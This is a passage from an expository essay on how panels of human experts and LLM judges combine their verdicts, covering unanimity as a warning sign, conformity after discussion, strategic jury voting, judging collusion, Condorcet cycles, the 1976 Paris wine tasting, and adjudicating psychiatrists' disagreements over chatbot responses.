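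A low all-wrong rate means a panel could outscore its best member, but a majority vote may not achieve this. Chen formed all 455 possible three-model panels from a group of 15 models. On average, the majority scored 2 points below the panel's best member on easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

### When agreement is too complete

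A unanimous verdict can also be a sign that something has gone wrong. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give the example of a police line-up in which the suspect is, before any witness looks, equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Witnesses pick him 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because he is the only person who fits the description, and then each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

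The probability of guilt starts at 50% and rises to 79% if one witness picks the suspect. It reaches 94% if three witnesses all pick him, then falls to 88% with five and 59% with ten. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, whereas ten at a biased line-up would all pick the suspect about a third of the time. Ten matching identifications are therefore mostly evidence that the line-up was biased, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. As more witnesses agree, the probability keeps falling towards 50% but never goes below it.

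Gunn and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. If all 23 judges voted to condemn a defendant, he went free. If 1% of trials are biased and the judges are as accurate as Gunn and colleagues assume, the probability of guilt is 99% with 20 votes to condemn, 79% with 22, and 59% with 23. The Talmud gives a different reason, that the court had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defense. The judges also talked to one another, which the calculation doesn't account for.

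About 97% of the climate research papers that take a position accept that humans have contributed to global warming. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* (2021) argues that 97% agreement among experts plausibly gives a layperson more reason to believe this than 100% would. Once a majority forms, other experts may adopt its view without examining the evidence, and their support then adds nothing. The presence of a few dissenters is a sign that this has not happened.

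In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the others follow the majority. If the others think for themselves, each has a 90% chance of accepting a true theory. Independent thinkers are then about 32 times as likely to produce a 95 to 5 split as complete agreement, while followers tend towards complete agreement. Support for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it, and if all 100 do, the support is only about as strong as if 86 did.

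Both arguments require judges who are fallible enough for honest unanimity to be surprising. If witnesses recognized a guilty man 99% of the time, all ten witnesses would pick him in about 90% of fair line-ups, so their agreement would be no reason to suspect a fault. Dellsén makes a similar exception for claims that experts could hardly get wrong, such as that the Earth is round.

Dellsén's argument also requires judges who could have followed one another, so it doesn't apply to a panel whose members mark alone. The line-up argument still applies, because a biased line-up can mislead witnesses who have never met. Dissent is reassuring only if the dissenters reached their views honestly. If a company pays three of 100 scientists to disagree, their disagreement doesn't show that the other 97 thought for themselves.

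In Kohli's data, unanimity was still the best sign of a correct answer. On MNLI, the majority was right on 90.9% of items when all nine judges agreed, 78.7% when one dissented and 62.9% when two did. Real questions vary in difficulty, and judges often agree because a question is easy. Gunn and colleagues instead assume that every fair line-up is equally hard, so in their model a long run of agreement requires either luck or a fault.

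The accuracy of unanimous answers still depends on the questions. When all four of Liu's models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The votes looked the same in all three cases, so an organizer would have to check a sample of unanimous answers to learn what accuracy to expect.

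## Discussion, conformity and voting with a stake in the result

A judge can notice a fault in a wine and still vote to give it a medal, in which case her vote doesn't reflect what she noticed. Her colleagues may have talked her out of her objection, she may have lost confidence after seeing their scores, or she may want the wine to win for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Rebuttal and discussion at ICLR

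ICLR, like NeurIPS, is a leading machine learning conference. It publishes its reviewers' ratings, so outsiders can compare what reviewers thought before and after they discussed a paper. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, began with the ratings from before the discussion and fitted a model to them. As in Cortes and Lawrence's model of NeurIPS, a paper's quality is whatever its reviewers' impressions have in common. The rest of each impression is error. If quality has a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of *v*, two reviewers' impressions of the same paper correlate at

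r = 1 / (1 + v)

Arbuzov and colleagues call *v* the review noise. For ICLR 2027 it is 4.21, which gives a correlation of 0.19.

They then simulated a conference for each year, using that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews. Each simulated conference accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings.

| Year | Papers reviewed | Correlation between two reviewers | Accepted papers that were in the top 32% by quality | Papers in the top tenth that were rejected |
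|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so reviewers did not become more erratic. But the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, because clearly high ratings became rarer. The ratings can't show whether the papers had become more alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give top marks.

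The model attributes only 0.7 points of the 5.4-point drop in 2027 to extra noise. It attributes the rest to two changes: the conference replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one, and papers had about three reviews each instead of four. The 2027 ratings date from early November 2026, when discussion had only just begun, so some reviews may have arrived later.

After reviewers give their first ratings, authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper and can change their ratings. Among the 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised about half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other ratings, and lowered about one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above it. Nearly all of the gain in agreement came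 from papers that the conference later accepted, and the records don't show whether the higher ratings led to the acceptances or followed them.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this convergence to find its effect by itself. They gave each simulated review a final rating copied from a real review that had started with the same rating, at a similar distance from its paper's other ratings. The simulated reviewers changed their scores as often as real ones do, but without learning anything about the paper. In the 2025 simulation, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that were in the top 32% by quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the newly selected papers were in that top 32%, compared with half of those they displaced.

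Suppose one paper has ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 6, and another has 5, 5, 6 and 6. The second is ahead, with an average of 5.5 against 5.25. If the first paper's only critic raises her 3 to a 6 just to match the others, that paper moves ahead with a unanimous 6, although the panel has learned nothing new about it and has lost one reviewer's independent assessment.

The replay does not show whether discussion made ICLR's real selection worse. It excluded new information by design, so the simulated list had little chance of improving, whereas a real rebuttal can correct a reviewer who misread a proof. Authors argue only in favor of their papers, so even honest changes of mind would mostly raise ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues cite another study of the same conferences, in which reviewers raised 27% of their ratings when authors replied and 2.7% when they did not, although authors with hopeless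 reviews may not reply. The replay also reproduced only about three-fifths of the real gain in agreement. The rest might come from several reviewers accepting the same good argument, or from reviewers following one another.

Comparison with a second committee would be a better test, because reviewers who learn something true about a paper should also move closer to people outside their discussion. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

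### Seeing other people's estimates

Conference reviews have no answer key, so the effect of discussion on their accuracy is hard to measure. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions with known answers, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They put the students into groups of 12 and paid them for accuracy. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered each question five times. Between answers, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

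Students who saw other people's estimates moved towards them, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain how both can be true:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two people guess 6 and 12. Their average, 9, is wrong by 1. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10, and the variance of their guesses is 9. After seeing each other's guesses, they move to 8 and 10. Both people are now closer to the right answer, and their average squared error has fallen from 10 to 2. The variance has also fallen, from 9 to 1, but the group's average is still 9, so it is no more accurate than before.

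Someone who consults a group is worse off if its members have seen one another's estimates, because the range of opinion no longer indicates how uncertain the answer is. In the experiment, students who saw other estimates became more confident than students who did not, and the right answer ended up about one place further from the middle of their ordered estimates.

According to *A normative theory of luck*, people follow others either because they think the others know more or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' study had little reason to feel uncomfortable, since they never met or spoke during the task. A junior grant reviewer sitting opposite a famous professor has both reasons to follow the professor's opinion.

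Other experiments have had better results. Becker and Brackbill found that influence reliably improved group estimates in networks where nobody had much more influence than anyone else. This can happen when people who know the answer change their estimates less, and so pull the others towards it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this resistance to improve a group's estimates.

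In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence on accuracy depended on how the first estimates were distributed. Groups were more likely to improve when those estimates included a long tail of very high guesses, which distort a simple average. When the estimates were spread more evenly, giving some members more influence than others tended to make the group less accurate. A panel that marks essays out of 20 cannot produce such extreme guesses, so it has less to gain from social influence that corrects them.

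Language models can drift even further from the truth. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another model's view. Besides moving towards that view, they sometimes moved away from it or past it to a more extreme position. Dhayalkar then simulated groups of 10,000 agents that followed the measured rules. Groups based on four of the eight models became confident of false claims, regardless of which agents were connected. A slight push towards belief in each exchange was enough, because it accumulated. The largest model had only 9 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

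### When judges hold different evidence

Keeping judges apart also prevents them from pooling what they know. Suppose one grant reviewer knows that a proposed trial needs 200 patients a year, and another knows that the hospital sees only 40. Neither fact alone is a reason to reject the proposal, so both reviewers vote for it. If they spoke even briefly, they would realize that the hospital has too few patients, and both would vote against it.

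Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, list three weaknesses of voting without discussion. First, evidence that many judges hold is counted many times. Second, a well-informed judge has no more votes than a poorly informed one. Third, evidence that matters only in combination goes unused if no judge has all of it. In their model, each person starts with some pieces of evidence, shares some of them and absorbs some of what others share. Everyone then votes for the answer favored by all the evidence they now have. Discussion consistently reduces the second and third weaknesses, but it can make the first worse.

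For example, four reviewers might each have found a different small flaw in a proposal, while a fifth has a vivid story about the applicant's last success. The story outweighs any one flaw but not all four together. The panel would reject the proposal four to one without discussion, and would also reject it if everyone heard all the evidence. But if the story is all that people remember from the meeting, all five vote to fund. Dietrich and Spiekermann find that discussion can do harm when some evidence is much easier to share or absorb than the rest, or when no two judges start with any evidence in common. In the second case, each piece of evidence influences only one vote at first, and a partial exchange then gives some pieces extra weight.

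Discussion also helps if it lets a group discover who its best judges are. In the simulations in *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging separate estimates worked better than discussion when members had similar skills. When good and bad judges were mixed, discussion eventually worked better because members learned whom to follow.

### When the panel's job is to agree

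Some panels meet to reach agreement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, set up "consensus development conferences" in response to Congress's alarm in 1976 at the rising cost of health care. According to IIED's *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, experts deliberated for three or four days about a technology such as dental implants and then issued a detailed statement. The NIH had produced 118 of these statements by 2007 and has since ended the program.

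A patient who reads such a statement can't check it, so she needs another reason to believe it. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that the experts' agreement gives her one if shared knowledge best explains it. Experts can also agree by luck, because the same bias misled them all, or because agreement suited them. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

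Miller sets three conditions that together make such explanations unlikely:

- The experts share standards of evidence and a basic framework for describing the subject, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. He doubts that this was true of the United Nations population conference in Cairo in 1994, where delegates could each interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" in their own way.
- The agreement rests on several kinds of evidence that all seem to point in the same direction.
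- The people who agree are socially diverse, which makes it less likely that a common interest or ideology explains their agreement.

In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Stegenga (2014) judges conferences by their procedure. He points out that a conference's conclusion usually can't be checked against the truth, because any independent sign of the truth would be more evidence for the conference to consider. His criteria are that a conference should include all the available evidence, assess it in several relevant ways, and narrow the range of opinion. From two examples, he concludes that conferences meet the first two easily and the third less easily.

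A conference can narrow the range of published opinion without settling anything. If a panel of experts declares dental implants "successful in suitable patients", a surgeon may take that to mean that the implant is still in the jaw after five years, and someone else that the patient can chew without pain. The statement would then fail Miller's first condition. It would probably fail the third as well if every expert on the panel made a living from implants, even if they had read many trials. On Miller's account, members of a group can also accept a statement as the group's position without believing it, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signer thinks.

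The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued that NIH conferences usually took place after researchers had already settled the main question. If so, the three days of deliberation added little, and a patient's reason to trust the conference's statement depends on how those researchers reached their view. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* takes a position between Solomon and two of her critics.

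### Voting as if the others were split

*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, 1996) points out that a judge may also vote against her own evidence even when nobody has influenced her and she wants only the right result. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other judges are split, so she should vote according to what she would believe if they were.

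Suppose three judges vote by majority on whether a wine is faulty, and half of all wines are. Each judge notices a fault in 50% of faulty wines and imagines one in 10% of sound wines. One judge notices no fault. On that evidence alone, the wine is 64% likely to be sound. But if her colleagues vote honestly, her vote matters only when exactly one of them has noticed a fault. The probability that a given colleague notices a fault while the other two judges do not is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, if the wine is faulty, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081, if it is sound. When her vote matters, the wine is therefore 61% likely to be faulty, and she should vote "faulty".

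If one judge always votes "faulty" for this reason and the other two vote honestly, the panel is right 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.6% if all three are honest. If all three reason this way, they reject every wine and are right half the time. The voting rule causes the problem in this example. If one "faulty" vote were enough to reject a wine, no judge could improve the result by voting dishonestly, and the panel would be right 80.2% of the time.

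Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to criminal trials in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Many courts require a unanimous jury to protect innocent defendants. But under that rule, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. Suppose half of defendants are guilty, and each of 12 jurors privately forms the right opinion 80% of the time and wants to convict only if at least 90% sure. If 11 jurors vote according to their private opinions and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are about a million to one even after the twelfth takes into account her own opinion that the defendant is innocent, so she should vote to convict.

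Her colleagues can work this out too, which makes their votes weaker evidence. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, the jurors reach an equilibrium in which no juror would gain by voting differently. With these numbers, jurors who privately favor acquittal vote to convict 58% of the time.

| Rule and behavior | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | almost none | 6.9% |
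| Unanimity, strategic votes | 0.69% | 34.5% |
| At least 7 votes out of 12 | 0.39% | 98.1% |

Under the 7-vote rule, honest voting is also the best strategy, so in this example juries that must be unanimous convict more innocent people and acquit far more guilty ones than juries using the 7-vote rule. When jurors vote strategically under unanimity, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises towards 0.84% as the jury grows, while under majority rule it falls towards zero.

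The model leaves out discussion. If jurors all want the same degree of certainty, they can tell one another their private opinions first and then vote on the combined evidence. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. People apparently reason somewhat as Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, but not in a way that produces the result they predicted.

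### Judges who gain from the result

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair to the figure skating gold medal by five judges to four. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said that the head of her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for help for France's ice dancers. She later retracted this claim. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians gold medals too, and the International Skating Union suspended Le Gougne and the head of her federation.

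In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared each judge's scores with the rest of the panel's scores for the same performance. He found that judges in both ski jumping and figure skating favored athletes from their own countries. In ski jumping, the other judges compensated by scoring those athletes slightly lower. In figure skating, they tended to score them higher, which suggests that judges were trading votes or voting in blocs.

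The way the two sports chose their judges may explain part of the difference. The international federation picked ski jumping judges for the Olympics, and more biased judges were less likely to be chosen. National federations picked the skating judges, and bias improved a judge's chances of being chosen.

Panels often discard the single highest and single lowest scores to limit the effect of a biased judge. This works against a lone judge, but if three of nine judges have agreed to inflate a score, at least two of their scores still count.

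After the scandal, the Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score. Judges could no longer prove that they had voted as promised, so trading votes should have become harder. But journalists and researchers could no longer identify biased judges either. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reforms. The Union had changed other parts of the scoring system at the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but it clearly did not eliminate the bias. The Union abandoned anonymous judging in 2016. Secret voting keeps one judge's vote from influencing another's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but two judges can still make a deal before either votes.

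Academic reviewers can trade favors as well, as the computer scientist Michael Littman described in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021). Conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but let reviewers say which papers they would like to read so that papers reach people who know the subject. Members of a collusion ring tell one another the titles of their papers, conceal their connections, ask to review one another's work and praise it whatever its quality.

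One dishonest review can be enough to lift a weak paper to the acceptance line. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, a paper with three reviews reached that line if its ratings, each from 1 to 4, added up to at least 7. A friend's 4 would get a paper there even if the honest reviewers gave it a 1 and a 2. An area chair might question such a wide split, but ratings of 4, 2 and 2 would also clear the line and look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

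### Rewarding judges for agreeing

An organizer who suspects favoritism or carelessness might reward judges whose scores match their colleagues'. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition with a similar rule. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average. A reader who wanted to win had to ignore her own taste and guess what the other readers would choose, knowing that they were guessing too.

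Paying judges to agree can destroy the information they have. When one of the wine judges notices a fault, the wine is 83% likely to be faulty. But judges miss half of all faults, so the chance that a given colleague will also notice one is only 43%. If the organizers pay her for matching that colleague, she can expect to earn more by reporting that the wine is sound. Once all the judges do this, they agree about every wine and collect every bonus, but their verdicts no longer help identify faulty wines. To prevent this, the organizers would need a payment rule under which judges earn the most by reporting what they notice.

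Paying for accuracy is safer, but it does not prevent conformity if judges can see one another's answers. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found that people conformed more when their pay depended on their own performance than when it depended on the group's, and that this made the group's decisions worse.

Judges can also have an incentive to conform without being paid for it. If a foundation reappoints only the teachers whose marks are closest to the panel's average, the teacher who ignores handwriting can keep her place by starting to reward it.

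## When experts apply different standards

Honest, careful and independent judges can still disagree because they value different qualities. A majority vote then combines answers to slightly different questions, and the result can contradict itself.

### Condorcet's cycle

Suppose three teachers have to pick the best of three essays, X, Y and Z. They agree completely about each essay's strengths. X is the most original, followed by Y and then Z. Y is the best argued, followed by Z and X. Z is the best written, followed by X and Y. But each teacher ranks the essays by the quality she cares about most.

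| Teacher's priority | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | X | Y | Z |
| Argument | Y | Z | X |
| Prose | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three teachers prefer essay X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever essay wins, a majority of the teachers prefers another. Condorcet discovered this pattern, and Schwartz traces the whole mathematical theory of voting to it in *Cycles and Social Choice*.

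If the chair holds a vote between two essays and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, X beats Y and then loses to Z. The chair can therefore choose the winner by choosing the order, even though both votes are honest majority votes.

If three judges were equally likely to rank three essays in any order, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6% of the time. A larger panel would not remove the teachers' cycle if the new members were evenly divided among the same three priorities.

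### Novel, sound and rejected

Yes-or-no votes can also conflict. Suppose a conference accepts papers that are both novel and sound, and three reviewers assess one paper.

| | Novel? | Sound? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each reviewer is consistent, most may find a paper novel and most may find it sound, while most deny that it is both. Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example with three criteria. If each of three reviewers faults a paper on a different criterion, all three vote to reject it, even though majorities consider it novel, sound and clear.

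List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always give consistent results if it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, counts every judge equally and treats every question in the same way. Many panels give up the last condition by voting on the criteria and letting those votes decide the outcome, or by voting only on the outcome.

If the criteria have right answers, we can compare the two methods. Suppose each of the three reviewers is right 80% of the time on each criterion, and their errors are independent. Voting on the criteria accepts 80% of the papers that are both novel and sound, while voting on the outcome accepts 70%. But voting on the criteria also accepts 9.3% of the papers that meet only one criterion, while voting on the outcome accepts 6.9%. The better method depends on whether the conference would rather risk rejecting good papers or accepting flawed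 ones.

The contradiction cannot arise if the reviewers differ only in how strict they are. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves the more general result that it cannot arise if the reviewers can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the reviewer in the middle. Reviewers 1 and 2 break this condition because they object to different things.

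### The 1976 Paris tasting

On May 24, 1976, the British wine merchant Steven Spurrier and his colleague Patricia Gallagher gave nine French experts ten red wines to taste blind. Four were from Bordeaux and six from California. The judges marked each wine out of 20. A Californian wine, the 1973 Stag's Leap Cabernet Sauvignon, won with an average of 14.17. Three Bordeaux came next: Mouton-Rothschild with 14.00, Haut-Brion with 13.94 and Montrose with 13.56.

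*Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time* (Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero, 2022) prints every judge's marks, including those of Spurrier and Gallagher, who tasted the wines but whose marks did not count. Counting the same marks in other ways produces different winners.

| Counting rule | Nine French judges | With Spurrier and Gallagher |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average mark | Stag's Leap | Stag's Leap |
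| Best total of ranks | Haut-Brion | Stag's Leap |
| Most first or joint first places | Montrose | Montrose |
| Most marks of 15 or more | Tie between Stag's Leap, Mouton-Rothschild and Haut-Brion | Mouton-Rothschild |

Five of the nine French judges preferred Haut-Brion to Stag's Leap, three preferred Stag's Leap, and one marked them equally. Stag's Leap still had the higher average because the three who preferred it marked it higher by a total of 9.5 points, while the five who preferred Haut-Brion marked it higher by a total of only 7.5. Averaging therefore gives more influence to judges who spread their marks widely. Odette Kahn's marks ranged from 2 to 15, while Michel Dovaz's ranged from 8 to 15.

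In *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically*, Ashenfelter and Quandt proposed converting the tasting's marks to ranks so that every judge would have the same influence. With all eleven judges included, Stag's Leap stays just ahead of Montrose, with a rank total of 41 to 41.5 (lower is better). Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero's *Wine Ratings* (2020) reports this result as a tie, and also counts how many judges gave each wine at least a certain mark.

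In 2009 Hulkower applied the Borda count, which gives a wine one point for each wine that a judge ranks below it. This is equivalent to adding ranks, but he counted only the nine official judges, and Haut-Brion won. Spurrier and Gallagher, whom he left out, had ranked it last and second to last, so including them drops it to fourth.

Ranks also have a drawback, because they can treat a half-point preference the same as a four-point one. Raymond Oliver preferred Stag's Leap to Haut-Brion by four points. Whether that should outweigh several slight preferences the other way depends on whether four points meant the same to him as to his colleagues, and there is no way to tell that from the marks.

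Later ratings do not settle the matter either. Gergaud and colleagues found that the Stag's Leap wine beat the Californian average in only one of the 27 years for which they had ratings. The judges may have overrated the 1973 wine, or 1973 may have been an exceptional year for the winery.

Developers who use panels of LLM judges face the same choice. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot move the result. Using the average instead would change more than half of the scores by over five percentage points on the two measures that depend most on professional judgment.

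### Three psychiatrists

The stakes are higher when experts judge how a chatbot responds to someone who is suicidal. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practicing on examples. They then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of AI.

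The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging all three ratings raised the range only to 0.22 to 0.56. They disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on ADHD, although the average difference was just 0.14 points.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was generous to those that seemed harmless. Expert B wanted responses that would encourage people to seek help, and so considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which are often unavailable to a chatbot, and gave the lowest ratings overall.

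The boundaries ratings are the best evidence that the psychiatrists had not simply misread the rubric. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and someone confused by the rubric would probably have been less consistent. C explained that a response earned a high rating only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When A gave a 4 and C gave a 2, the average was 3, which neither would have defended.

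Some of the other evidence is weaker. Jafari and colleagues take a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries to mean that some psychiatrists rated responses low where others rated them high. But alpha can also be negative when judges rank the responses in the same order, if some consistently give higher scores than others. They also read Expert C's high scores for harm as a sign that C considered the responses dangerous, but elsewhere they describe the scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which would mean that C saw little danger.

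A more detailed rubric could have specified whether an explicit reminder was necessary. That would have raised agreement, but the person writing the rule would have had to side with one of the psychiatrists.

Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement may have come from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so it is only a rough estimate.

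Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. They then edited a small language model to imitate each expert, with and without those criteria. The criteria made the model worse at predicting the scores of seven experts and better for only one. The editing method may have been at fault, but the researchers suggest that experts cannot put all of their judgment into words, and that some explanations may be rationalizations made afterward. The psychiatrists also explained their approaches after they had finished rating, so those approaches may have been less orderly in practice than they sounded in the interviews.

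### When adjudication helps

Sending disagreements to an adjudicator works well when someone has overlooked something. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked people to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. If these people disagreed about a passage, or OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged an error they had missed, medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the passage.

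A single checker found only 21% of what the medical experts decided were errors. The checkers all agreed that there was an error in only six passages, so their unanimous answers would have made a poor answer key. By that key, 98% of GPT-5's alarms were false, although 90% were correct according to the medical experts' decisions.

Two medical experts reviewing the same passage disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time, even though most people who miss a factual error would presumably accept the correction. The adjudicators read the comments of whoever had flagged the error, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have misled them.

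Adjudicators can record what kind of disagreement they settle. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tests AI on the records of cancer patients, a senior hematologist separated slips that would not change a clinical decision from cases where two annotators reached different conclusions about a patient's care. The hematologist's answer became the official one either way, but readers can see from this classification how often it replaced a serious difference of opinion.

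*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a more ambitious approach. The developers interview senior experts about real AI responses, write down the standards the experts seem to share, and ask other experts to apply them. They accept that some disputes reflect "reasonable pluralism", or deep disagreement among reasonable experts. These go to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it cannot agree.

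There is a good case for publishing a standard, because a developer has to choose how a chatbot will behave, and outsiders can criticize a published standard more easily than an unstated one. Written standards can also produce agreement. Two experts who had not helped write the standards agreed when sorting news sources into types (alpha = 0.83) and when judging whether responses were politically neutral (alpha = 0.72). An LLM judge built on the standards agreed closely with experts about which sources were bad (kappa = 0.79), while two judges built without expert guidance scored only 0.03 and 0.30.

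The agreement on neutrality mainly shows that experts can apply the same definition. Under that definition, a one-sided answer counts as neutral if the user asked for one side. An expert who thinks this is wrong can still apply the rule correctly and so raise the agreement figure. The developers acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets, and that a single label can hide meaningful ambiguity.

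*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical way to tell whether a task behaves as if each item has one true label or as if the true label differs from person to person. If there is one true label, judges may miss it because the item is hard, they have a lasting bias, or they are tired or distracted, and a good adjudicator can correct these errors. If the true label differs between people, overruling a judge only replaces her standard with someone else's.

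In a single case, the adjudicator can ask the judges to respond to one another's reasons. If a reviewer changes her mark after a colleague points out that a study has no control group, she probably hadn't noticed. If she had noticed but thinks the study didn't need one, the adjudicator has to decide whether she is making a scientific mistake or applying a defensible standard. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, because one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a defensible view of what a chatbot should do.

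### Reporting the distribution

Organizers can also publish the range of judgments without choosing one. If seven of ten experts call a response safe and three call it unsafe, the label can be "70% safe, 30% unsafe". *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes such labels, which developers can use to teach a model that some answers are disputed.

A majority vote can hide a dissenting opinion that readers need. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three LLM judges on claims for which the evidence conflicted, and each judge had the option of saying that it did. In 27 cases the panel wrongly took a side. In 13 of these, one judge had declined to take a side and was outvoted, so publishing all three votes would have preserved the warning. In the other 14, all three judges took the same side, so publishing their votes would have made the mistake look more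 certain.

Percentages do not show why experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start, so that readers know which standard each rating reflects. A reader would then know that a response earns a 4 under a standard that accepts a referral to a professional and a 2 under one that requires an explicit reminder. A crisis hotline could use the ratings that suit its callers. The developer of a general chatbot would still have to choose a standard without knowing whether the next user is curious or in danger.

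Reporting the distribution of judges' opinions also requires more judges than reporting a single verdict. Even if 80% of psychiatrists share a view, three chosen at random will split two to one 48% of the time. Some recorded opinions will be mistakes, so organizers should let judges correct misreadings before publishing the remaining disagreement.

A foundation with one scholarship can publish all the marks, but it still has to pick a winner. It should choose its counting rule before anyone sees the marks because, as the Paris marks show, someone who chooses the rule afterwards may be able to decide who wins.

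## Expert verdicts compared with later outcomes

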